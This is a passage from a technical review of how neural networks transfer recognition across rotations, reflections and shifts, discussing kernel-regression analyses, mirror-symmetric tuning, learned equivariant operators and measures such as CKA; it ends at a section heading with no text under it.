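The gain from adding fully seen objects is the most informative part of the result. Two views of a partly seen aeroplane are no more alike because the network has also seen 30 other aeroplanes from all sides. Similarity between the trained and tested views therefore can't explain why accuracy rises, although it may explain the success with small rotations. The gain was mainly in rotations in the picture plane, and it also appeared when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the partly seen ones were block figures, or the reverse. (In those runs the relevant chance level can be 10%, because a network that recognises a block figure as such only has to guess among the ten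 block figures.)

The same pattern appeared with half the training images and in networks that had first learned to classify photographs. When Cooper and colleagues added random picture-plane rotations of all the training images, the networks became highly accurate on those rotations, but a large gap remained for other orientations. A test with lamps shows why the map needs checking against the images. Most lamps look the same when they turn about their own axis, so a seemingly varied range of orientations produced almost no variety in the images.

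These results seem to conflict with those of Jang and colleagues, whose networks hardly transferred picture-plane rotation from one face to another. Their networks saw faces upright and at one other angle, either 90° or 180°, whereas the fully seen objects here appeared at every angle in between. The intermediate angles may help a network connect distant ones. Jang and colleagues also used 388 faces, compared with only 50 objects here. Neither study tested which difference matters.

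### Predicting the map

Cooper and colleagues wrote their description of the pattern as a formula, so that they could compare it with the measured accuracy. For a new orientation θ, A(θ) measures how close it is to a trained orientation, E(θ) measures how close it is to a picture-plane rotation of one, and S(θ) measures how similar the silhouettes are. The prediction is a weighted combination, which in its simplest form is

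f(θ) = w₁A(θ) + w₂E(θ) + w₃S(θ).

Suppose a network has seen an aeroplane only from directly above, with its nose at the top of the picture. The three components would rate new views roughly as follows.

| New view | Small rotation (A) | Picture plane (E) | Silhouette (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted by 10° | high | high | high |
| Nose turned to the right of the picture | low | high | low |
| Rolled over to show its belly | low | low | high |
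| Seen from the front | low | low | low |

With 40 fully seen objects, the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was above 0.8 in every condition. A random map and a map that marked only the trained orientations both did much worse. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation unexplained (1 − 0.8²), and it measures whether predicted and measured accuracy rise and fall together, not whether their values match. Cooper and colleagues also chose the weights to fit the maps they were predicting. The correlation therefore shows that three simple quantities can summarise a map, but it doesn't show that they can predict one for a new kind of object.

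Of the separate components, small rotations predicted the map best when few objects were fully seen, while picture-plane rotations predicted it poorly. As more objects were fully seen, the picture-plane component improved and the small-rotation component got worse. The silhouette component seems to matter least, since an earlier version of the model without it still predicted the maps better than either of the other two components alone.

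People do not show the same divide between rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* that Shepard and Metzler's subjects compared block figures accurately and took no longer for rotations in depth than for rotations in the picture plane. The paper's network turns a picture into a three-dimensional pattern of activity that it can rotate, and it reproduces human accuracy on such figures. The failure with depth is therefore specific to ordinary classifiers trained in this way, not a limit on neural networks in general.

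Cooper and colleagues suspect that the failure occurs because some parts of an object block others from view. *Not all Views are Created Equal*, a 2024 study they cite, examines the extreme case of accidental viewpoints, where the camera's position obscures the object's three-dimensional structure. Cooper and colleagues also argue that the information must be available because the networks could tell all the objects apart in every orientation they had trained on, but this doesn't follow. An aeroplane may have a hump on its back that identifies it from above, but a network that has only seen its belly has no information about the hump. Recognition in part of the dark region on the map could therefore be impossible for any observer.

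The maps also come from fairly small networks. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that most large models of the time did badly on unusual poses but Gemini did very well, so a map for one network may be a poor guide to another.

### Do shared features carry the transfer?

Cooper and colleagues looked for the source of the transfer in the layer just before the output. They compared each neuron's activity in the trained range of orientations with its activity in other orientations, using a score similar to the neuron invariance score of Jang and colleagues. For objects seen in only some orientations during training, higher invariance was associated with higher accuracy. Scores were clearly higher in the orientations to which the network generalized than in the others.

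The invariance scores for fully seen objects showed the same division and mostly lay within about 0.1 of the scores for partly seen objects in the same orientations. But the networks recognised fully seen objects almost perfectly in every orientation, so high accuracy did not require invariance, as with the categories that Jang and colleagues transformed in training.

The proposed explanation is that objects share features. For example, several aeroplanes may have the same wing shape, and a neuron that detects it learns from the fully seen aeroplanes to respond at many angles. The neuron then responds at those angles to a partly seen aeroplane with that wing, without further training. In support, Cooper and colleagues show the images that most strongly activate randomly chosen neurons. The fully and partly seen objects in these images often have visible parts in common.

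A feature that several aeroplanes share cannot identify any one of them, so the network would have to recognise a combination. Suppose that recognising a partly seen aeroplane takes three features, and that each fully seen aeroplane has a 5% chance of sharing any given one. If these chances are independent, the probability that N fully seen aeroplanes cover all three features is

(1 − 0.95ᴺ)³.

This is about 6% for N = 10, 26% for N = 20 and 66% for N = 40, so shared features would explain why transfer grows with the number of fully seen objects.

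If shared features carry the transfer, there should also be less transfer between objects with little in common. The closest thing to a test is the set of runs that combined aeroplanes with block figures. The results were largely the same as within one kind of object, although an early report of these runs had only one trial per condition. Block figures have no wings or tails, so if shared features carry the transfer, they must include simple ones, such as corners and long straight edges.

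All this evidence is correlational, and image similarity could produce much of it. A tilt of 5° hardly changes the picture of any aeroplane, so most neurons respond as before and the network usually gives the right answer. A large turn in depth changes every picture greatly. Invariance would then rise and fall together for fully and partly seen objects, and accuracy would follow, even if the network transferred nothing from one object to another. As in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, more varied training could also raise invariance and accuracy separately. A fairer comparison would hold image similarity and the number of fully seen objects constant.

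*Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues, 2021) came closer to a causal test by changing how networks learn. The researchers trained some networks ten times longer, adjusted how others rescale their activity, and penalised a third group for responding differently to two images of the same category. They then tested whether accuracy on new combinations of object and condition improved together with a score for the neurons.

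Sakai and colleagues calculated that score by multiplying a neuron's invariance by its selectivity, which is how strongly it prefers one category, and taking the square root. A neuron with an invariance of 1 and a selectivity of 0 scores 0, and one with 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. Both properties matter because, according to *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), a neuron that is selective for one car model and invariant to viewpoint responds similarly to that car in trained and new views.

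Across all the study's networks, the score had a correlation of 0.891 with accuracy on the new combinations. The study also made 36 comparisons with ordinary training.

| Change in the neuron score | Comparisons | Accuracy improved |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 26 | 23 |
| Did not rise | 10 | 6 |

If a higher score and improved accuracy were unrelated and the comparisons were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence is therefore weaker than the correlation suggests, and the six improvements without a higher score suggest another mechanism or a flaw in the score. The penalty results best support the invariance explanation, because accuracy improved in all ten cases where the penalty raised the score. But a penalty during training can alter everything else the network learns. Experimenters avoid this problem by changing the activity of a network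 that has already been trained.

### Mirror views learned from other objects

Experimenters can also test where an invariance comes from by training networks on different material. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco et al., 2024) did this for a pattern known from monkeys. In one face-processing area of the macaque brain, neurons respond alike to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to the front view, so their activity is invariant to mirror reflection but not to viewpoint.

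Farzmahdi and colleagues tested networks on 225 computer-generated objects, each shown in nine views from one profile to the other. For each object and layer, they measured how much the activity differed between each pair of views. If a layer treats mirror images alike, view j differs from view k as much as it differs from the mirror image of k. Their index of mirror symmetry is the correlation between these two sets of differences. In AlexNet trained on photographs, the index for faces, chairs and aeroplanes was below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer.

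The rise takes two steps. First, training makes the last convolutional layer roughly equivariant, so that mirroring the image mirrors the layer's map of activity. The next layer then pools activity from all positions, which removes the difference. If T mirrors the image, ρ mirrors the map h(x), and p averages over positions, then

p(h(T(x))) = p(ρ(h(x))) = p(h(x)).

For example, a nose detector with three positions could give activities of 1, 0, 0 for a left profile and 0, 0, 1 for a right profile, both of which average 1/3. If the detector responded only to noses that point left, the right profile would give 0, 0, 0, and averaging would not make the two profiles match. When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the fully connected layer with an average over positions, the index hardly changed.

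They then trained one small architecture on four image sets, none of which had a face category, and measured its response to faces.

| Training images | Treatment of mirror images | Mirror-symmetric response to faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | The objects have matching left and right sides | Considerable |
| House-number digits | Most digits are asymmetric | Very low |
| Digits, half of them mirrored | A mirrored 7 is still labelled 7 | Considerable |
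| The same digits, half of them mirrored | A mirrored 7 belongs to a separate class | Low |

The last two networks were trained on the same images, so exposure to mirrored shapes was not enough to produce invariance to reflection. The labels also had to make reflection irrelevant. A network that learned this invariance from digits then responded similarly to faces and their mirror images, which is direct evidence that an invariance can transfer to a category absent from training.

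The study also supports a role for shared local features. Farzmahdi and colleagues found the quarter of each image's pixels that most affected the mirror-symmetric units, kept only those pixels, and shuffled the patches they formed. The symmetric response largely remained, but it disappeared when they greyed out the important pixels instead. The units thus respond to a collection of parts in almost any arrangement, so they would be poor at telling two similar faces apart. The networks trained on animals or digits had no labels for faces, so the experiment shows invariance in a layer but not successful recognition.

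The effect also depends on architecture, since a vision transformer did not show the same peak. In the published reviews, a reviewer pointed out that the study did not test whether networks need mirror-symmetric units to become fully invariant to viewpoint. Farzmahdi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models became fully invariant without them.

The digit experiment implies that reflection in a transfer test may not be new to a network, even if the network has never seen the test category. A reflection-invariant network that has learned an object's left profile could recognise the right profile, 180° away, but fail on the front view in between. Its accuracy map would have a second peak far from the training range. For cars and boats, that peak would be weak evidence of learning, because their front and back halves look roughly alike and the early layers of untrained networks already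 give mirror-symmetric responses to these objects.

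## Calculate when transfer needs no learned symmetry

A network trained on images of a nail at 44° and 46° will almost certainly recognise the nail at 45°, because the new image differs from the training images by only a few grey pixels. The network can interpolate between them without having learned anything about rotation. For wider gaps between training examples, an experimenter can calculate how a network would classify new images based only on their similarity to the training images. The pixel baseline serves a similar purpose, but this calculation uses the similarity measure determined by the network's architecture.

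### One digit without its upright pose

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2025) rotated every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to N equally spaced angles, which gave each image an orbit of N versions. They then removed the upright images of one digit, such as 5, from the training set. With eight angles, the training set still contained 5s at seven angles and every other digit at all eight. They tested whether the networks could classify upright 5s.

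Perin and Deny trained a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. All three did about as well on new images in familiar poses as on the training images, and far worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, did not help, but adding enough angles let the networks recognise the missing pose.

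The test is unfair for 6 and 9. When the upright 6s are missing, the training set still contains upside-down 9s labeled "9". Perin and Deny averaged over all ten choices of missing digit, so this problem can lower the average by at most 20 percentage points.

A network that had learned rotation from the other nine digits should not need close neighbours of the missing pose, so the benefit of extra angles suggests that the networks were filling gaps. But extra angles also provide more examples of rotation, which may have helped the networks learn it. To separate these explanations, Perin and Deny calculated how well a network could do without learning rotation at all.

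### Very wide networks and fixed similarity

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, such as the number of black pixels that two images share. Kernel regression gives each training image xᵢ a weight αᵢ and predicts the label of a new image x from

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

It sets the weights so that f gives the correct label for every training image, +1 for class A and −1 for class B. A positive prediction for a new image means "A" and a negative one means "B".

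Kernel regression cannot learn that rotation preserves identity, because the kernel is fixed before training. Training on a 7 at eight angles does not make an upright 5 more similar to a tilted 5. The 7s affect the prediction only through their similarity to the other images.

A very wide network behaves in almost the same way. When only a new readout learns, a training step on x changes the score for x′ in proportion to the overlap h(x)·h(x′). When all the layers learn, a small step changes the score in proportion to g(x)·g(x′) instead, where g(x) lists, for each weight in the network, how much the score for x would change if that weight changed slightly. This overlap is therefore a kernel.

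In an ordinary network, g(x) changes as the weights change. In a wider network, more weights contribute to fitting the training labels, so each changes less. According to Perin and Deny, Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel, which they named the neural tangent kernel, stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width, if the starting weights are scaled in the usual way. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives the same result as kernel regression, on average over random starting weights.

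### The error on one missing point

The calculation uses one orbit of N versions from each class. The 2N points form a ring on which the classes alternate (A, B, A, B and so on), and the similarity between two points depends only on the number of steps between them. The similarity table K is therefore circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

Suppose one A is missing from training and kernel regression predicts its label from the other points. The error follows in four steps.

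1. Give the missing point a weight of zero, because it was not used in training. Then y = Kα for all 2N points, where y holds the training labels and the prediction for the missing point. Since α = K⁻¹y, the entry of K⁻¹y for the missing point is 0.
2. Write y = s − εe. Here s is the list of true labels, e is 1 at the missing point and 0 elsewhere, and ε is the error. The entry of K⁻¹s for the missing point must then equal ε times the matching diagonal entry of K⁻¹.
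3. An eigenvector of K is a pattern that K only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves around the ring. The alternating labels in s form the wave with the highest frequency, whose eigenvalue is λ_N. K⁻¹ divides this wave by λ_N, so the entry of K⁻¹s for the missing point is 1/λ_N.
4. All the points have equivalent positions on the ring, so the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are equal. Each is the mean of the inverse eigenvalues, ⟨1/λ⟩.

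The error is therefore

ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩,

and the prediction is the true label times (1 − ε). An error of 0 gives the exact label. The answer is right as long as ε is below 1 and wrong when ε is above 1, because the prediction then has the wrong sign.

### Four points with opposite outcomes

The smallest useful case has two shapes, each upright and inverted. Let each point have similarity 1 to itself, a to each of its two neighbours, which belong to the other class, and b to the opposite point, which is the other version of the same shape. Each wave's eigenvalue is the sum of the similarities in the first row, each multiplied by the wave's value at that point. For the alternating wave, this is 1 − a + b − a.

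| Wave around the ring | Eigenvalue | a = 0.6, b = 0.3 | a = 0.1, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 2a + b | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − b | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − b | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 2a + b | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Error | | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| Prediction when the true label is +1 | | −2.0 | 0.18 |

With a = 0.6, the inverse of the last eigenvalue is 10 and the mean inverse is (0.4 + 1.43 + 1.43 + 10)/4, or about 3.3, so the error is 10/3.3, or about 3.0. With a = 0.1, the error is 0.91/1.11, or about 0.82.

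The first network fails on the missing version and the second succeeds, but neither has learned a symmetry. The similarity between the two versions of a shape is 0.3 in both cases, and only the shapes' resemblance to the other class differs. With b = 0.3, the network classifies the missing version correctly once a falls below about 0.21.

Real images rarely form such a regular ring. If we measure similarity for the nine-pixel nail and corner as the number of shared black pixels divided by five, the upright nail has a similarity of 0.4 to the upright corner and 0.6 to the inverted one. The two nails have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and the two corners 0.4. Perin and Deny handle such irregularities by averaging all the similarities between points the same number of steps apart. Here the averages are a = b = 0.5, and the formula gives an error of 1.25. Exact kernel regression has an error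 of 0.94 if the inverted nail is missing, which is just low enough to give the right answer, and 1.27 if the inverted corner is missing. The formula roughly estimates how hard the pair is but misses the difference between the two shapes.

### Class separation and the density of angles

Moving the classes further apart raises λ_N, which makes the formula's numerator smaller, while adding angles makes its denominator larger. When similarity changes gradually around the ring, many of the extra waves have eigenvalues close to zero, so their inverses are very large.

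Suppose the similarity between versions of the same shape falls from 1 to 0.84, 0.55, 0.36 and 0.30 at distances of 45°, 90°, 135° and 180° around the ring. Similarity between classes follows the same curve, scaled down by a constant factor. The table gives the error on one missing version.

| Similarity between classes, relative to the curve | Two angles per class | Four angles per class |
|---|---|---|
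| 80% | 1.67 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.36 |

In both rows, the answer is wrong with two angles and right with four. With four angles, the missing point has trained points from its own class 90° away on either side, while with two, the nearest is 180° away.

We can use the same numbers to see why transfer is harder to a category that appears only upright in training. Suppose the training set in the bottom right case has all four versions of B but only the upright version of A. The short formula covers only one missing point, so the predictions have to come from the full regression equations. For a true label of +1, they are 0.28 for A rotated 90° in either direction and −0.05 for A rotated 180°. Kernel regression therefore transfers to the quarter turns but not to the half turn, again without learning anything about rotation.

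Perin and Deny found the same two influences in pairs of MNIST digits rotated to eight angles. λ_N rose with the distance between the averages of the two orbits. The mean inverse eigenvalue was larger for tighter orbits, in which each image lies close to the orbit's average. A nearly round 0 has a very tight orbit because rotation hardly changes it. Across many pairs, the formula closely tracked the error of exact kernel regression for an MLP and roughly matched the errors of ordinary trained MLPs.

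The agreement was looser with more images. Perin and Deny took 13 images from each of two digit classes and averaged the formula's error over all pairs of orbits. This average correlated with the exact error but did not match its size. They then used all ten digits, with 13 images each, and compared the predicted accuracy with that of a trained MLP. Both accuracies rose gradually with the number of angles, without the sudden jump that Perin and Deny would expect if the network had discovered rotation.

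The calculation also suggests an experiment that removes more and more poses on either side of the missing one. A network that fills gaps should get worse as these poses are removed, but one that has learned rotation and applies it to this digit should also be able to use a distant pose. Kernel regression on the same training set shows how much decline to expect from similarity alone.

### When the architecture has the symmetry built in

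Kernel regression can generalise perfectly if the kernel already ignores the transformation. In the four-point example, the two versions of a shape then have a similarity b close to 1. With b = 0.99 and a = 0.5, the two middle eigenvalues are 0.01, their inverses are 100, and the error is only 0.02. As b approaches 1, the mean inverse eigenvalue grows without limit and the error goes to 0.

A convolutional network with global average pooling has such a kernel for shifts in position, because it averages each filter's responses over the whole image. Shifting an object does not change these averages if any part that leaves the image on one side re-enters on the other. Perin and Deny found no error beyond numerical rounding when they tested this architecture on shifted digits. When a fully connected layer replaced the averaging, the network was still convolutional but did not generalise well,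 because its last layer gives different weights to different positions.

This guarantee holds only if the symmetry matches the transformation. The averaging network had low but nonzero errors on rotated digits, and the averaged formula was less accurate for it than for the other networks. Perin and Deny suspect that the network uses local details that different rotations share. When they made the filters non-overlapping, the network failed on some pairs of digits.

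*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares an MLP with a rotation-equivariant network, both trained on orientations between 0° and 90°. Across the whole circle, the equivariant network's worst error was 1.17 times its error on the trained orientations, compared with 107 times for the MLP. This comparison requires inputs with a definite orientation. If the training inputs are clouds of points scattered equally in all directions, rotating them produces more clouds of the same kind, so even the MLP is not tested on anything new.

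Training on every transformation of every item can have much the same effect as building the symmetry into the network. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) proves that, at infinite width, the predictions of networks trained this way, averaged over different starting weights, match those of a kernel averaged over the transformations. A single network's predictions may still differ from the average across networks. The theorem does not cover the missing upright 5, because the training set omits one transformation of that digit.

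### Networks whose features change

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not built into their architecture. Their theory supports this for supervised networks of infinite width, whose features stay fixed. For ordinary networks, their evidence comes from experiments on MNIST, and they accept that networks that learn new features might do better, at least in some cases.

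Biscione and Bowers found that training on rotated buses made networks more invariant to the rotation of chairs. With a fixed kernel, training on buses could not change the similarity between two views of a chair, so the result shows that assuming fixed features can miss part of what a real network learns about a transformation. The result is compatible with the failure on MNIST because their test did not require naming.

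Modular addition is a clearer case where the fixed-kernel theory predicts failure and real networks succeed. It works like addition on a clock with p hours, so 9 + 5 = 2 when p = 12. In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues proved that a network whose kernel barely changes must train on at least a constant fraction of all possible sums to generalise, however large p is. The proof applies to learning methods that have no built-in preference among the numbers. Networks whose kernel changes more and whose weights stay small can generalise from a fraction that shrinks as p grows. In the trained networks, the kernel hardly changed until they had fitted the training data, and then it changed a great deal. Test accuracy rose only later, a delay known as grokking. Perin and Deny trained their networks for 1,000 epochs, which would have allowed time for a similar delayed improvement,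 but none appeared.

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) discusses the failure on MNIST and studies a kernel method that can adapt. The method fits the training data, finds the input directions that most affect the output, gives those directions more weight in the kernel, and repeats. Trained on a random half of all sums with p = 61, it gets the other half right.

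The method succeeds by learning symmetries of addition. The sum a + b stays the same if a and b are swapped, or if one increases and the other decreases by the same amount. Tomàs and colleagues showed that the learned weights encode these symmetries. They then started the method with weights that encoded only the swap and trained it on a random half of the sums for p = 29. It got a test pair (a, b) right exactly when the training set contained (b, a).

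Similarity between the inputs cannot explain that result. The input has a separate position for each possible first number and each possible second number, so the encodings of (3, 7) and (7, 3) do not overlap. Success depended on whether training had included the transformed partner, as expected if the method had learned the transformation.

Even this method can fail if the experimenter holds out the wrong items. Tomàs and colleagues trained it on all the sums for p = 61 except the doubles, such as 4 + 4. Every remaining pair then had its swapped partner in the training set, and the method learned only the swap. Swapping the numbers in a double changes nothing, so the swap did not connect the doubles to any training example, and accuracy on them was 0%. Removing one more randomly chosen pair left its swapped partner unmatched in the training set, and accuracy rose to 98%. Failure on one symmetric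 set of held-out items is therefore weak evidence that a method cannot learn symmetries.

Tomàs and colleagues point out that handwritten digits differ from modular addition, where a symmetry connects any two inputs with the same answer, so learning the symmetries solves the whole task. But two people's 5s differ in ways that no rotation can produce. A network can learn a great deal about 5s without learning rotation, and even if it did learn rotation, it would still need to recognise different handwriting.

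### Learning to go beyond the trained angles

One way to improve transfer with digits is to train the network to undo rotations. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) did this with MNIST digits, excluding the 9s, on a random chequered background. They trained at five angles, from −72° to 72° in steps of 36°. The network turned each image into 70 numbers, and an operator φ (a fixed rule for changing these numbers) represented a rotation by one step. For an image rotated by k steps, the network applied the inverse of φ k times. Dinh and Deny trained the network to produce the same numbers for two rotated versions of an image after this correction, and to identify the digit from the result.

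This is the conversion to a standard form that Pitts and McCulloch proposed, but inside the network. It can reach new angles because repeating a one-step rotation covers the whole circle. At test time, the network tried all ten rotations and chose the one whose corrected numbers were most similar to those of reference images.

| Network | Trained angles | New angles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74–79% | 25–32% |
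| Operator set in advance, network finds the angle | 87% | 86–87% |
| Operator learned, network finds the angle | 85–89% | 86–87% |

When Dinh and Deny gave the network the true angle, both versions scored 95–96% at every angle, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong rotation. The results depended a good deal on the training procedure, which supplied the angle between images and trained the learned operator to return to its starting point after 70 repetitions. All the digits appeared at all five training angles, so the experiment shows extrapolation to new angles but does not test transfer from some digits to others. Dinh and Deny also note that nobody has yet shown that such methods work on new transformations in large, complex datasets.

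A small transformer can extend a symmetry beyond its training range with only category labels as supervision. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained one to classify three-dimensional objects from the coordinates of points on their surfaces. They transformed the training objects by small amounts, then tested the network on larger rotations, shifts and changes of size. The network remained largely invariant. DeepSets, an older architecture for sets of points, did much worse and fell almost to chance on large shifts.

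How the transformer compares points makes rotation easy to learn. Its attention mechanism sets how much one point influences another using a weighted product of their coordinates. With suitable weights, this is the ordinary dot product, which rotation leaves unchanged. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1, and it is still 1 after a quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that the trained network's attention barely changed when they rotated an object. For shifts, attention concentrated on one landmark point, and the rest of the network could subtract that point's position from the others.

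These results suggest that ordinary supervised training can sometimes produce a symmetry that extends beyond the training examples. They also support Perin and Deny's emphasis on architecture. The same transformer needed far more transformed examples to learn stretches and shears, which change the angles between points, and it still learned them less well. An image classifier that receives pixels has no comparably direct way to compute a quantity that rotation preserves. Every object category appeared in transformed versions during training, so the experiment does not show whether the network would apply what it learned to a category it had seen in only one pose.

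## Compare internal activity and decisions across the transformation

The kernel calculation shows how a network would classify transformed items if training left its features unchanged. To find out what training did to a particular network, an experimenter can compare its recorded activity for x and for T(x). There are several ways to make this comparison, and they can give conflicting results for the same network.

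### Measures of internal agreement

The simplest measure is the distance between h(x) and h(T(x)). Like Biscione and Bowers's similarity scores, it needs scaling, in case the network gives all images similar activity. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, divided it by the average distance between x and other images x′:

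invariance = 1 − d(x, T(x)) / mean d(x, x′).

Here d is the mean squared difference across a layer's units. The result is 1 if the transformation leaves the activity unchanged, 0 if it changes the activity as much as switching to another image would, and negative if it changes the activity more than that.

A linear classifier ignores activity that does not help tell items apart. The experimenter trains it on a layer's activity for untransformed items and tests it on the activity for transformed ones. If it identifies the transformed items, some direction in the layer's activity encodes item identity for both versions. However, the network's output may not depend on that direction. The classifier may also succeed because the two versions already overlap in their pixels, so the experimenter needs to compare its score with the similarity baseline.

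The distance measure and the classifier can both miss an equivariant code that moves identity information to other units. To detect such a code, the experimenter fits a single linear map M for all items so that h(T(x)) ≈ M h(x). *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced this method.

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid fitting a map. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the items are to one another before and after the transformation. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the activities for items i and j, after subtracting the average activity, and let K′ᵢⱼ be the same quantity for the transformed items. Then

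CKA = Σ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ K′ᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 1 if the pattern of similarities stays the same. Rotating or reflecting a layer's activity preserves these similarities, so a CKA below 1 rules out exact equivariance of that kind, but a CKA of 1 does not show that the activity follows any particular rule.

The table applies these measures to the shared and separate toy networks from earlier, with shapes A and B.

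| Measure | Shared network | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance for A, from scaled distance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on upright shapes, tested on inverted ones | both correct | undecided on both |
| Linear map fitted to A and B | exact | exact |
| Linear map fitted to A, tested on B | exact | wrong |
| CKA | 1 | 1 |

In the shared network, inverting A changes one of three units by 1, so d is 1/3. Replacing A with B changes two units, so the distance between A and B is 2/3 and the invariance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the upright unit were twice as active, the invariance would fall to −1, below the separate network's score, although no answer would change.

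The separate network has a perfect CKA, and a map fitted to both shapes is exact, because inversion moves activity from one detector to another. Fitting the map to A alone distinguishes this network from the shared one. In the shared network, the simplest map that fits A switches off the upright unit, which is also correct for B. In the separate network, the map moves activity between the two A units, so it doesn't predict which unit an inverted B will activate. Experimenters can therefore hold out shapes when fitting a map, as well as when testing a network's answers.

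### A linear map inside AlexNet

Lenc and Vedaldi transformed AlexNet's input image, inserted a linear map after one of the five convolutional layers to compensate, and trained the map so that the remaining layers would classify the image correctly. Without a map, flipping images vertically raised AlexNet's error from 43% to 75%. The fitted maps also showed which channels (each the outputs of a single filter across the image) were approximately invariant.

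| Layer followed by the map | Error after a vertical flip | Channels invariant to a vertical flip | Channels invariant to a horizontal flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 55% | 54% |
| 2 | 46% | 18% | 51% |
| 3 | 46% | 34% | 62% |
| 4 | 48% | 32% | 89% |
| 5 | 51% | 18% | 99.6% |

AlexNet responds similarly to an image and its horizontal flip, and its error on flipped images was only 44% without any map. This invariance develops mainly in the later layers. The last layer has little invariance to vertical flips, but a linear map still recovers most of the accuracy.

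Flipping an image only rearranges its pixels, which is a linear operation, so a linear map fitted to the pixels would be exact. The full recovery at layer 1 is therefore not evidence that AlexNet had learned anything about vertical flips. A fitted map, like the classifier, needs to be compared with a pixel baseline.

The results also depend on what the map is trained to do. Lenc and Vedaldi also trained maps to reproduce the activity for the transformed image rather than to restore the right label. From layer 3 onwards, these maps came closer to the target activity but led to more classification errors. A small difference in activity can therefore greatly affect the output. Training on labels has its own drawback, because the map may do part of the recognition itself.

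Lenc and Vedaldi learned maps for rotation from images without cats, then used them to estimate the tilt of cats' heads in randomly rotated photographs. With layer 3 features, the average error was 15.0° using the maps and 13.2° using features computed from images that had actually been rotated. Always guessing the same angle gave an error of 86.9°. The maps therefore generalize beyond the images used to fit them, although AlexNet itself had seen cats in training.

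*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) criticises the method because it covers only affine maps (a linear map plus a constant), which limits it to convolutional layers. Fitting the map also requires optimisation, and the result is hard to interpret.

### When a measure assumes the wrong rule

Some measures require the experimenter to specify in advance how activity should change, and the experimenter can get this wrong even for a simple filter. For example, if a filter measures the change in brightness from left to right, rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and reverses its sign. An experimenter who assumed that the output would only rotate would find a large error, even though the filter is perfectly equivariant.

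Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrated the problem with networks that process sets of points. They compared CKA with the local equivariance error, an older measure that assumes a rule for the output and calculates how fast the output departs from it as the input starts to rotate. In both columns below, lower values should mean more equivariance.

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
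| Equivariant by design | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| MLP trained on rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| MLP trained without rotated copies | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained MLP | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The older measure ranks the untrained network first and the exactly equivariant network last. The untrained network ranks first because its output hardly responds to any change in the input, including rotation.

CKA scores can also be misleading. Schlesinger and colleagues built an exactly equivariant code that included squared activities, which no linear map can carry from one orientation to another. Linear CKA fell to 0.74, still far above the 0.007 for a non-equivariant filter. When they relabelled a filter's outputs without losing any information, CKA dropped almost to its chance level. They estimate that level by shuffling the pairs, so that each item's activity is compared with the activity for some other transformed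 item. The toy networks show why this baseline is necessary. With only two shapes, CKA is 1 even after shuffling, so a perfect score is uninformative.

Schlesinger and colleagues found that training ordinary networks on rotated copies raised the last layer's CKA on most of the tasks they tried. The exception was adding colour to grey images, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position.

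A high CKA cannot distinguish invariance from equivariance. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) scores the two properties separately. It finds the combinations of image positions whose activity correlates most strongly between x and T(x). The equivariance score is the average correlation, and the invariance score also requires the combinations to be the same for both versions. The method was tested on ResNet-18 with small rotations, shifts and changes of size. In the deepest layer, training on transformed copies raised equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41, so the layer was still far from invariant.

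In a vision transformer, invariance never rose much above 0.06. But Lin and colleagues left out the class token, which isn't tied to any image position and usually feeds the readout. The low score may therefore be weak evidence about the activity behind the network's answers. Schlesinger and colleagues also found that a regular mixing of channels wrongly registers as lost information in the equivariance score.

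### The same answer from different parts of a digit

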